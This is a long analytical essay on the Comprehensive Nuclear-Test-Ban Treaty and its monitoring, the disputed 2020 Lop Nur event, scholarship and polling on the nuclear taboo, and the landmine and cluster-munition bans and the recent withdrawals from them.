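The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, however small. The nuclear powers interpret this as a ban on any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each splitting atom on average causes at least one more to split. They may still conduct "subcritical" experiments, which compress plutonium with ordinary explosives but let the reaction die out.

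Negotiators worked on the test ban treaty in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996. India then blocked it, complaining that it set no date for the nuclear powers to disarm. Australia took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

The treaty will enter into force 180 days after 44 named countries have ratified it. These countries took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. China, Russia and Britain wanted the list to include India, Pakistan and Israel, so that the established powers would not bind themselves while these three stayed free to test. The rule ensures that the treaty binds no country until all 44 have ratified it, but it also gives each of the 44 a veto. Nine of them are now blocking its entry into force, including six that have signed the treaty.

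### How the monitoring stations work

A permanent inspectorate cannot exist until the treaty enters into force. But a preparatory body in Vienna, the CTBTO, has already built most of the monitoring network, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Type of station | What it detects | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
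| Infrasound | Sound too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |

Seismic stations are the main tool for detecting underground tests. An explosion pushes outward in every direction and produces strong compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock they pass through. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves that shake the ground from side to side. Analysts compare the two kinds of wave to tell an explosion from an earthquake, and they use the arrival times at several stations to locate the source.

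Shock waves can show that something exploded, but only radioactive material can prove that the explosion was nuclear. A nuclear explosion produces radioactive xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with rock and can seep out through cracks, although a deep, well-sealed test may leak none. After North Korea's first test in October 2006, which was smaller than one kiloton, a station in northern Canada detected xenon about two weeks later.

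According to CTBTO (2026), the network can detect explosions anywhere in the world of about 500 tons or more, about 3 per cent of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 expected a similar number of posts to detect most underground explosions only if they were at least 5,000 tons. Near old test sites, analysts may recognise blasts of a few tons by comparing new signals with records of earlier explosions.

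The treaty provides for inspections to investigate smaller or doubtful events. Any member could request one, and if 30 of the 51 countries on an executive council agreed, inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. No inspections can take place until the treaty enters into force.

### Laboratories in place of test sites

In 1995 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, concluded that the country could be confident in its existing warheads without testing them. The Clinton administration then promised the weapons laboratories large budgets to study the warheads in other ways.

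The programme tries to predict how an ageing warhead would behave. Technicians take warheads apart and look for cracks and corrosion. X-ray machines photograph mock-ups as they implode, and giant lasers squeeze pellets of fuel to pressures close to those in a bomb. Physicists put the measurements into computer models, then check the models against the results of old nuclear tests. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a study from a German foreign policy institute, reports that the United States has also carried out 34 subcritical tests since 1992 and that the whole programme costs $10 billion to $16 billion a year.

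Countries with more data from past tests can therefore do more without new tests, as long as they have the machines to use that data. The table counts each set of simultaneous explosions by India or Pakistan as one test.

| Country | Tests | Last test | Position on the CTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 715 | October 1990 | Ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 | Ratified |
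| United States | 1,054 | September 1992 | Signed only |
| France | 210 | January 1996 | Ratified |
| China | 45 | July 1996 | Signed only |
| India | 3 | May 1998 | Has not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 | Has not signed |
| North Korea | 6 | September 2017 | Has not signed |

The United States gave up little that it still needed when it stopped testing. The heads of its laboratories and the commander of its nuclear forces review the arsenal every year and have not asked for a test, despite fair concerns from supporters of testing that the plutonium in the warheads is getting old and that the models depend on Cold War data. SWP finds no unresolved problem that urgently requires a test. Britain could draw on American data, and France and China both finished the tests they most wanted before they stopped.

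China nevertheless gave up more than the others. It had conducted only 45 tests, with poorer instruments, and could have used more tests to design smaller warheads. India may have given up more still. K. Santhanam, a scientist who helped run India's 1998 tests, said in 2009 that its hydrogen bomb had fallen short of its intended power and that the country needed to test again. India has not tested since, probably because doing so would endanger the civilian nuclear trade that the United States and other suppliers opened to it in 2008.

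Simulation cannot have caused the first halts, because Gorbachev and Congress stopped the tests before the American simulation programme existed. Simulation later made it acceptable to turn a temporary halt into a permanent one, because the laboratories could no longer argue that the weapons would decay without tests. Lack of need for tests explains the timing in Washington better than either simulation or public fear. Public fear mattered most in Kazakhstan, and in 1995 it made it clear to every government that a test would damage its standing abroad. The bargain over the NPT also mattered, because the nuclear powers had to offer other countries something in return for not building the bomb.

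### Countries that tested anyway

India announced five nuclear explosions on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan announced six on 28 and 30 May. Crowds celebrated in both countries, where pride and fear of the neighbour outweighed any fear of testing. The United States and Japan imposed sanctions, and India and Pakistan then declared moratoria on testing, which they have kept. The Indian tests also showed a limit of monitoring. India said that its two explosions on 13 May were each smaller than a kiloton, and seismologists abroad found no trace of them.

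North Korea tested in 2006, 2009, 2013, twice in 2016 and in 2017. Its last explosion was by far the largest, at well over 100 kilotons by most estimates. The monitoring network detected all six tests and the Security Council imposed increasingly heavy sanctions, but the programme continued despite this. CTBTO (2026) counts only ten occasions on which any country has tested since the treaty opened for signature, all involving countries that had not signed it.

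India's tests in 1998 met the condition in a 1992 American law for the United States to resume testing, but later presidents have kept the moratorium by choice. In October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty that would have made it binding, by 51 votes to 48, when ratification needed 67 in favour. Polls suggested that about four in five Americans supported a ban. Opponents doubted that the arsenal would stay reliable without tests and that cheating could be detected. Both doubts were reasonable at the time, because the laboratories had not finished their new machines and most of the monitoring stations did not exist. Most of the stations have since been built, but the Senate has not voted again.

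Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, during the war in Ukraine, to put itself in the same legal position as the United States. It remains a signatory and says it will not test first.

### The dispute over Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told diplomats in Geneva that China had held a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating the CTBT, according to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). Christopher Yeaw, a colleague of DiNanno's, later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded "a singular explosion" of magnitude 2.75 about 720 kilometres away, at China's old test site at Lop Nur (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of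 alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

China called the accusation groundless and said that the United States was looking for an excuse to test. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said that the monitoring network had found no event that looked like a nuclear test (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). On 17 February Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. They were far below 500 tons, so the data could not show what caused them or rule out a Chinese test.

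The signal was much weaker than those from earlier tests at Lop Nur. Dengler (2026), in *Not My Fault*, compares it with ten known Chinese tests from the 1990s, which had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5. Each additional unit of magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so even the weakest of those tests shook the ground about 140 times as hard.

DiNanno said that China had hidden the blast by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity. The hot gas expands before it reaches the walls, so it pushes less hard on the rock and produces weaker seismic waves. The State Department estimates the explosion at about 10 tons if solid rock surrounded the device. In hard rock like that at Lop Nur, a cavity can weaken the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, so a decoupled explosion could have been 200 to 400 tons.

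SWP thinks such a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments are much smaller. But this reasoning is partly circular, because the yield is that high only if China set off the explosion in a cavity, and the main reason to think it did is the belief that it was hiding a nuclear test. Ten tons of ordinary explosives in solid rock could have produced a similar signal.

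SWP also suggests that the second event was the cavity collapsing. The positions that Floyd published are nearly 60 kilometres apart, which does not fit a blast and a collapse in the same place, but they could easily be wrong because such weak signals are hard to locate. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute that Liang quotes, found stronger compressional waves than shear waves, as an explosion would produce. It warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it, and it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Rodgers and Bermudez also found satellite pictures inconclusive in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

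China had a motive to test, since even an explosion below 100 tons can help with the safety of warheads or the design of small ones, and it has expanded the tunnels and buildings at Lop Nur. The United States may also have secret evidence. The public evidence makes a small explosion plausible but does not prove that it was nuclear. Inspectors might have found out more, but the treaty's inspections cannot begin until it enters into force, and China and the United States are among the nine countries whose ratification it still needs.

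Governments could open their test sites to each other without the treaty. The Biden administration invited the other four established nuclear powers to observe work in Nevada, but China and Russia declined. In 2023 the American official Jill Hruby proposed that the United States, China and Russia bring radiation detectors to each other's subcritical experiments. The Trump administration has worked on better detection instead. On 30 September 2026 it blew up ordinary explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

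### Trump's order and the moratorium in late 2026

At the end of October 2025, Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War, as his administration calls the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the military, tests warheads. Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, so Trump may have meant missile tests. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon played down the order. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the administration took no active steps towards a test explosion in 2026, but the association believes the White House is still considering one.

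In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th country to ratify the treaty, which 188 have signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but are not parties, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Kommersant reports that Russia blames the United States for the delay in bringing the treaty into force. The Russian foreign ministry said in September that Russia still observes its moratorium, and its envoy in Vienna warned in November that Russia would respond if others resumed testing. The monitoring network has money problems, and in August the American contribution for 2026 had not arrived.

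The United States would need six to ten months to prepare even a simple test, and two to three years for one with full instruments. It would learn less from testing than its rivals would. Experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expect other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. The United States therefore has a strong interest in the halt whether or not its voters fear testing. China and Russia have more to gain from new tests and are restrained mainly by the American response and other countries' anger.

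## Whether a taboo explains why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since. No treaty among the nuclear powers forbids their use, and no nuclear-armed country has joined the 2017 treaty that does. Some scholars credit a nuclear taboo, a norm that using these weapons is wrong in itself and not only unwise. If they are right, public revulsion helped achieve something more important than any limit on testing or arsenals. Others think leaders held back because they had better options or too much to lose.

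### Tannenwald's argument

In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) argues that a taboo against using nuclear weapons developed after 1945 and made American leaders less likely to use them. She does not claim that it was the only restraint. Fear of retaliation adequately explains why the superpowers did not attack each other once both could hit back. It does not explain why the United States held back in the early years, when it had a monopoly and then a huge lead, or why it did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, even though it lost the war. Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982 either, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

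In Tannenwald's account, the norm can restrain both leaders who think using the bomb is wrong and leaders who have no such scruples but expect its use to appall voters, allies or officials.

Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, traces the norm against using nuclear weapons to the worldwide antinuclear movement, non-nuclear governments and the United Nations, which promoted it against American wishes. In the 1950s many American officials expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary ones, as most new weapons had. The stalemate between the superpowers reinforced the norm only in the 1960s, after it had begun to form. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that American approval of the 1945 bombings fell from 85 per cent just after the war to 45 per cent in 2015, though most people who had lived through the war had died by then.

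### Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf

In November 1950, during the Korean War, a State Department official warned that an atomic attack would do far more damage to world opinion than conventional bombing with the same military results. He wrote that the bomb had the status of "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Later that month President Harry Truman let reporters think he was considering its use, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. Truman privately ruled it out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had military reasons to agree. They had few bombs and wanted to keep them in case of war in Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere.

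By 1953 the United States had over a thousand bombs, and Eisenhower wanted to treat them like any other weapon. At a National Security Council meeting on 31 March, he and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" around them would have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb", a remark that stayed classified until 1996. This is some of Tannenwald's best evidence, because both men were speaking in private about a constraint they resented. Even so, in May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the Korean truce talks failed. China accepted terms within weeks, so Eisenhower never had to decide. Tannenwald grants that this was partly luck but argues that the norm had delayed the decision.

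In Vietnam, American leaders had plenty of nuclear warheads and targets. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation played very little part in the decision not to use nuclear weapons. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, found them abhorrent, and McNamara said he had privately advised both presidents never to use them first, contrary to official policy. When the army commander in Vietnam set up a secret group in 1968 to study nuclear options for defending the base at Khe Sanh, officials in Washington shut the group down because they feared a leak. But officials also worried that a nuclear strike would bring China into the war.

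Richard Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his staff drew up Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after huge protests that October. Tannenwald treats this as a case where other people's belief in the taboo restrained a president who did not share it. It is weaker evidence than her cases from the Johnson years, because the marchers were protesting against the war, knew nothing about the plan, and would have objected to its conventional bombing too.

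By the 1991 Gulf War, senior officials defended the norm themselves. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, "Let's not even think about nukes." John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said "we just don't do things like that". President Bush decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical weapons, though his government let Iraq believe it might.

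Powell also recalls in his memoirs that Cheney asked for a study of nuclear options anyway. The study found that seriously damaging one armoured division spread across the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons, which confirmed Powell's doubts about their usefulness. The United States was also winning easily without them. Tannenwald replies that the country had such good conventional weapons partly because earlier leaders had looked for alternatives to nuclear ones. That is plausible, but leaders would also have looked for alternatives if they had merely found nuclear weapons clumsy.

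### The rival explanations

| Explanation | Why a leader holds back | What would make use more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy or its allies could retaliate | An enemy with no means of retaliating |
| Lack of usefulness | Other weapons would do the job as well | A target that only a nuclear weapon could destroy |
| Tradition of non-use | Use would ruin the country's reputation | Stakes high enough to outweigh the condemnation |
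| Taboo | Use is wrong | A change in beliefs about right and wrong |

The political scientist T. V. Paul proposed the tradition of non-use as a weaker alternative to the taboo. Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition?*, objects that a real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear powers keep plans for nuclear war and have considered carrying them out in several crises. In his account, governments deterred themselves because they understood how horrific a nuclear attack would be and saw that it would damage the attacker's reputation. Each decision not to use the bomb then strengthened the precedent. Because the tradition rests on interests, leaders could abandon it if their circumstances changed. Paul was already worried in 2010 that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had widened the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons.

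Paul and Tannenwald disagree less than their terms suggest. Tannenwald treats Eisenhower's fear of world opinion as a norm constraining him from outside, while Paul treats it as concern about damage to the country's reputation. Both explanations depend on other people being horrified by the bomb, since otherwise a country that used it would lose no standing.

Whether a taboo explains the restraint matters for judging how long it will last. *How Durable Is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?* compares the taboo with the norm against bombing cities and concludes that the taboo is much more fragile than most analysts think. Britain and the United States condemned the bombing of civilians in the late 1930s, but within a few years both were firebombing German cities.

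### Telling a taboo from prudence

A leader who accepts a taboo refuses to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of a nuclear strike, as a merely prudent leader would. The best evidence for a taboo should therefore come from cases in which a strike looked both safe and useful. Tannenwald searches the records of such cases for officials who called nuclear use wrong or unthinkable rather than disadvantageous. But officials often gave moral and practical reasons together. McNamara said in 1997 that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would have been "neither militarily desirable nor morally acceptable", and denied that world opinion was a reason for not using them.

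Samuel Cohen was a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Pentagon. In 1965 he unintentionally ran something close to an experiment when he described several imaginary weapons to State Department planners. One would use a nuclear explosion above the battlefield to drive metal projectiles into the target, causing only conventional damage there. In another, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners opposed all of them. Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off any nuclear explosive in war, whatever its effects.

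This is strong evidence against the view that leaders held back only because nuclear weapons were useless or killed too many people. It is weaker evidence against the view that they held back out of prudence. Thomas Schelling argued that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons is valuable because everyone can see it, whereas countries would argue endlessly over a limit on the size of nuclear weapons. An official with no moral objection to nuclear weapons might still defend that line to keep other countries from crossing it.

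Newer weapons may make it easier to tell whether a taboo or the expected death toll has held leaders back. Accurate, low-yield warheads could destroy a bunker while killing fewer civilians. This should make nuclear use more likely if leaders have been worried about the death toll, but should make little difference if people condemn every nuclear explosion.

### What Americans told the pollsters

Survey experiments also test for a taboo. Researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a story, so any difference in the answers beyond chance must come from the change. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino told about 750 Americans that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria. The president could destroy it with either conventional or nuclear missiles, which were expected to kill the same number of civilians. Among those told that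 both strikes had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent preferred the nuclear one. Among those told that the conventional strike's chance was only 45 per cent, just over half did. *Atomic Aversion* concludes that Americans have only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judge them mainly by how well they would work.

Their story had few deaths and a frightening enemy. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) described a strike that was much harder to justify morally, modelled on Truman's choice in 1945. Iran attacks American forces, and the United States can either fight on to Tehran, losing 20,000 more troops, or bomb a large Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. Of about 780 Americans surveyed, around 56 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to the ground war, and 48 per cent preferred one that would kill two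 million. About two-thirds preferred a conventional air attack that would also kill 100,000. According to War on the Rocks, at least 59 per cent in every version would have supported a president who ordered the strike, even if they would not have chosen it themselves.

Support was about 11 points lower for the nuclear attack than for a conventional attack that killed the same number of people. This gap is a rough measure of aversion to the weapon itself, which was real but small. Multiplying the civilian deaths by 20 lowered support for the nuclear strike by only about 8 points, which weakens the case for a public taboo just as much.

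*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (June 2026) reported a larger version of the Iran experiment. In the autumn of 2024, 2,957 paid online volunteers, with equal numbers of men and women and roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, were divided into 14 groups. The expected American deaths in the ground war ranged from 100 to 40,000, and another version mentioned political opposition to the war but no deaths. The bomb would kill either 100,000 or two million civilians. Opponents of nuclear use became more accepting of it as the expected American losses rose, which should not have happened if they thought it simply forbidden. There was significant support for killing two million Iranians even when the expected American deaths were only 100.

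The volunteers weighed deaths inconsistently. Saving 8,000 troops won more support if it reduced American deaths to zero than if it reduced them from 20,000 to 12,000. When the volunteers later saw the two nuclear strikes side by side, the one that would kill 100,000 became more attractive as the lesser evil. People with harsh views on matters such as the death penalty were more willing to bomb. This suggests that feelings about punishment and about one's own soldiers can overwhelm an aversion to nuclear weapons. That is more troubling than the cool attention to military results that Press, Sagan and Valentino describe.

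### Other countries and military opinion

In 2022 Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino published similar experiments which found that many people in Britain, France and Israel, as well as the United States, would support a nuclear strike that had a military advantage. An American policy paper of 1950 assumed that Americans would rally behind a nuclear war but that many more foreigners would doubt it was just. Schwartz (2024) tested this assumption with surveys in the United States and India that varied which country used the weapon. Support ranged from 37 to 54 per cent, he wrote in Lawfare, and was no lower when an ally or partner carried out the attack. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons.

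If that result holds, leaders since Truman may have overestimated how badly friendly countries would react. Their belief could still have restrained them, but a leader who learned it was wrong would have one less reason to hold back.

People with military training seem more divided. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports a survey of 750 American veterans and serving troops in June 2025, as Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Forty-four per cent said they would obey an order to take part in a nuclear attack on a city, 42 per cent said they would refuse and 14 per cent gave another answer. About a fifth thought nobody should ever use nuclear weapons. The share who thought the president alone should decide whether to use them fell by 10 percentage points during the two-week survey.

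Charli Carpenter, who directs the laboratory behind the survey, thinks these results may show the taboo getting stronger, but the evidence for a trend is weak. Each of the three periods includes only a few hundred of the 750 respondents, so chance could account for much of the fall, and doubts about who should give the order may reflect distrust of a particular president. An article by members of the team, reprinted in Iran Daily, offers better support. When they repeated the question about a last-resort strike to end a ground war, most civilians and most military respondents opposed the strike, and many called the question itself immoral.

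### Whether the surveys say anything about leaders

That contrast with the 2017 result is a reason to treat any single percentage with caution. Sagan and Valentino gave respondents a choice between two terrible options and told them the bomb would probably work. Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery argued in 2020 that this design hid a widespread belief that attacking civilians is wrong. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such hypothetical scenarios leave out the politics of a crisis, when opponents, allies and the press would argue against the strike. They instead used Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons during the 2016 election campaign.

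However, real crises do not always produce more restraint. In December 2002, as an invasion of Iraq approached, a Washington Post-ABC News poll cited by Paul found that six in ten Americans would accept a nuclear response to a chemical attack on American troops. The poll concerned a real enemy and a real war, although nobody had yet used any weapon.

A stronger defence of the taboo is that presidents and generals, who make the decision, may accept a norm that most voters do not. McNamara's private advice is an example. Reid Pauly's 2018 study of American war games from the Cold War found that the policymakers and officers who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a 2025 essay, accepts that the surveys provide impressive evidence about public attitudes but calls the research theoretically flawed as a guide to why governments hold back.

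The surveys therefore cast doubt mainly on one part of Tannenwald's argument, the claim that voters would punish a president for using the bomb in a hard war. Records from the 1960s document American leaders' moral objections fairly well, and the surveys do not show otherwise. If public revulsion restrained leaders, it probably did so by shaping the beliefs of officials and allied governments over decades, and it might not stop a president who did not share those beliefs.

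### Russia's threats since 2022

Nearly all this evidence comes from the United States. The war in Ukraine tested a leader whom voters and a free press could not easily restrain. When Putin announced the invasion on 24 February 2022, he warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he raised the alert level of Russia's nuclear forces. That September, with his army in retreat, he threatened to use every available means to defend Russian territory and said he was not bluffing. American officials feared that he might use a tactical nuclear weapon if Russian lines near the city of Kherson collapsed, and privately warned Moscow of catastrophic consequences if he did.

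Russia left Kherson in November 2022 without using a nuclear weapon. Ukrainian troops later seized part of Russia's Kursk region, and Ukrainian drones struck bases for its nuclear bombers. Russia loosened the conditions for nuclear use in its doctrine in November 2024, but it has used only conventional weapons.

Each of the rival explanations can account for this. The United States might have entered the war, and a small nuclear weapon would have achieved little against scattered troops. The reaction of Russia's partners fits Paul's account best. In November 2022 Xi Jinping publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons, and a summit of the G20 large economies, including Russia, called both "inadmissible". China and India were buying much of the oil that funded the war, so Putin had practical reasons to care what they thought. Nothing in the public record suggests that he considered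 nuclear use wrong.

Russia's nuclear threats are themselves a setback for the taboo in its strict form, which should make such talk unacceptable. Putin and his officials repeated them for years, and the consequences were bearable. The threats also had some effect, as fear of escalation led the United States and Germany to delay sending tanks and longer-range missiles to Ukraine. Horror of nuclear weapons may discourage leaders from using them, but it also gives a government that threatens to use them more power over others. That power diminished as Western governments sent most of the weapons anyway and Russia did not carry out its threats.

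## Bans made without the major powers: landmines, cluster munitions and the 2017 nuclear treaty

Public revulsion at nuclear weapons may have influenced leaders over decades. Since the 1990s, campaigners and a group of mostly small and middle-sized countries have tried to use revulsion more directly, by creating treaties that ban a weapon outright without waiting for the United States, Russia or China to join. These treaties banned antipersonnel landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017.

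The three campaigns shared a method. Doctors and aid workers documented the injuries the weapon caused, especially to civilians. Campaigners then presented the weapon as a humanitarian problem and asked whether any military use could justify the harm. Sympathetic governments took the issue out of consensus forums, where a single country can block a decision, and set a deadline for finishing a treaty. They preferred a strict ban without the largest users to a weak one with them, and hoped that stigma would gradually restrain the countries that stayed out.

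### The campaign against landmines

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive that goes off when someone steps on it or touches a tripwire. Armies use mines to slow enemy infantry and protect their own positions. Some cost as little as $3 to make, and mines can stay live for decades. In the early 1990s, surgeons in Cambodia, Afghanistan and Angola were treating farmers and children who had stepped on mines long after the fighting had moved on. The Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month.

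Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and a group of American Vietnam War veterans, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. The US Congress suspended exports of the mines that year, and in 1995 Belgium became the first country to ban them. But governments had to agree unanimously when they revised the existing international rules on mines in May 1996, and the new rules restricted only some types.

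Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, broke the deadlock in October 1996. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), he closed a conference of 50 governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa in fourteen months and sign a finished treaty. Negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for changes including an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay, and did not sign after the other governments refused.

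The Oslo talks opened the day after Princess Diana's death. She had walked through a minefield in Angola that January, and her death brought the cause more attention. In October the ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Nobel committee said there were probably more than 100 million mines in the ground, a figure most specialists now think was far too high. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa.

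Members promise never "under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer antipersonnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear mined land, though many have obtained extensions for clearance. The treaty does not cover antitank mines or mines that a soldier sets off by remote control.

The landmine treaty has no permanent inspectorate. Governments report their own stocks every year, and the ICBL's researchers compare these reports with other evidence in an annual survey called Landmine Monitor. Inspections mattered less than in the nuclear treaties, because a country that hid a few thousand mines could not use them to disarm or conquer a neighbour by surprise.

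### What the landmine treaty achieved

According to the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor, cited in Global Rift, 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles and have together destroyed more than 55 million mines. Before the campaign, more than 30 countries exported antipersonnel mines and more than 50 made them. By the late 1990s the open trade had almost stopped, even among countries that had not signed the treaty, and the number of producers later fell to about a dozen. Global Rift reports that the number of countries contaminated by mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024.

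Casualties also fell. Landmine Monitor recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013, including victims of improvised mines and other unexploded weapons. Clearance and the destruction of stockpiles probably explain part of the fall. But wars were also ending in some of the most heavily mined countries, including Angola, and better surveys and warning signs would have saved lives without any treaty.

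The effect on countries outside the treaty is harder to judge. The United States hardly used antipersonnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, and in some years of the 2010s Myanmar was the only government that Landmine Monitor found laying new ones. Campaigners see this as evidence of stigma, but few armies in those years were defending long front lines, where mines are most useful. When India and Pakistan came close to war in the winter of 2001–2002, a few years after the treaty was signed in Ottawa, India laid roughly two million mines along the border.

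In 2025, mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people, the most since 2020, according to the Associated Press report *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (ABC News, 2026). About 84 per cent were civilians, and half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria. Researchers found new mine use by the governments of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. The mine trade has also partly revived, since the United States agreed in late 2024 to supply antipersonnel mines to Ukraine despite its own export moratorium.

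### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bomblets. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. In the last days of its 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel fired cluster munitions holding up to four million bomblets into the country's south. That November, governments again failed to agree on new rules by consensus, and Norway invited those that wanted a ban to Oslo.

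Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, write that these talks differed from those that had failed in four ways: governments committed to the goal before negotiating, set themselves a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included campaign groups. Ninety-four countries signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in December 2008, and it now has a little over 110 members.

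The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has both self-destruct and self-deactivation features. Germany and France had shells of roughly this kind and could keep them. This suggests that governments gave up old weapons more readily than new ones. Members have still destroyed all their declared stocks, which held about 179 million bomblets.

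Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in the current war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023. MAG (2026), a mine-clearing charity, reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, nearly 240 per cent more than in 2024. Wan and colleagues argue that the convention nevertheless means that using these weapons damages a country's reputation. The United States did suffer such damage, as several allies openly objected to the supplies, but this did not stop the deliveries.

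### Fear of the weapon or sympathy for its victims

People in Cambodia or Mozambique had good reason to fear mines, but the 1997 treaty owed much to Canada, Norway, Austria and Belgium, where people ran almost no risk of stepping on one. People in those four countries acted mainly out of sympathy for distant victims. Photographs of amputees and Princess Diana's visits made the victims' suffering vivid. In the test ban campaign of the 1950s, by contrast, parents were worried about fallout in their own children's milk.

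Sympathy could succeed because most of the ban's supporters gave up very little. A 1996 Red Cross study of 26 conflicts concluded that mines had seldom been decisive and had often injured the soldiers who laid them. Fifteen retired American generals and admirals, including the Gulf War commander Norman Schwarzkopf, publicly called a ban militarily responsible. Several of the countries that signed had lost peacekeepers to mines in Bosnia and Cambodia.

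Most members were therefore not practising coordinated restraint. Canada would not have laid mines along its border even if the treaty had failed, and its decision did not depend on what Russia did. The exceptions were countries that expected to need mines against a neighbour. Finland, which has a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia, did not join until 2012.

### The withdrawals

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made mines and cluster munitions more attractive to Russia's neighbours. Five of them have left one or both of the treaties banning these weapons. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a country notifies the United Nations.

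| Country | Treaty | Notified | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania, which had never owned cluster munitions, was the first country to leave the convention banning them. Its government argued that Russia was using these weapons in Ukraine and that a country preparing to defend itself should not give up an effective weapon. The five countries that left the landmine treaty gave similar reasons. Finland said in a statement reprinted by Counter-IED Report that Russia's war had changed Finland's defence needs and that it still supported the treaty's humanitarian aims.

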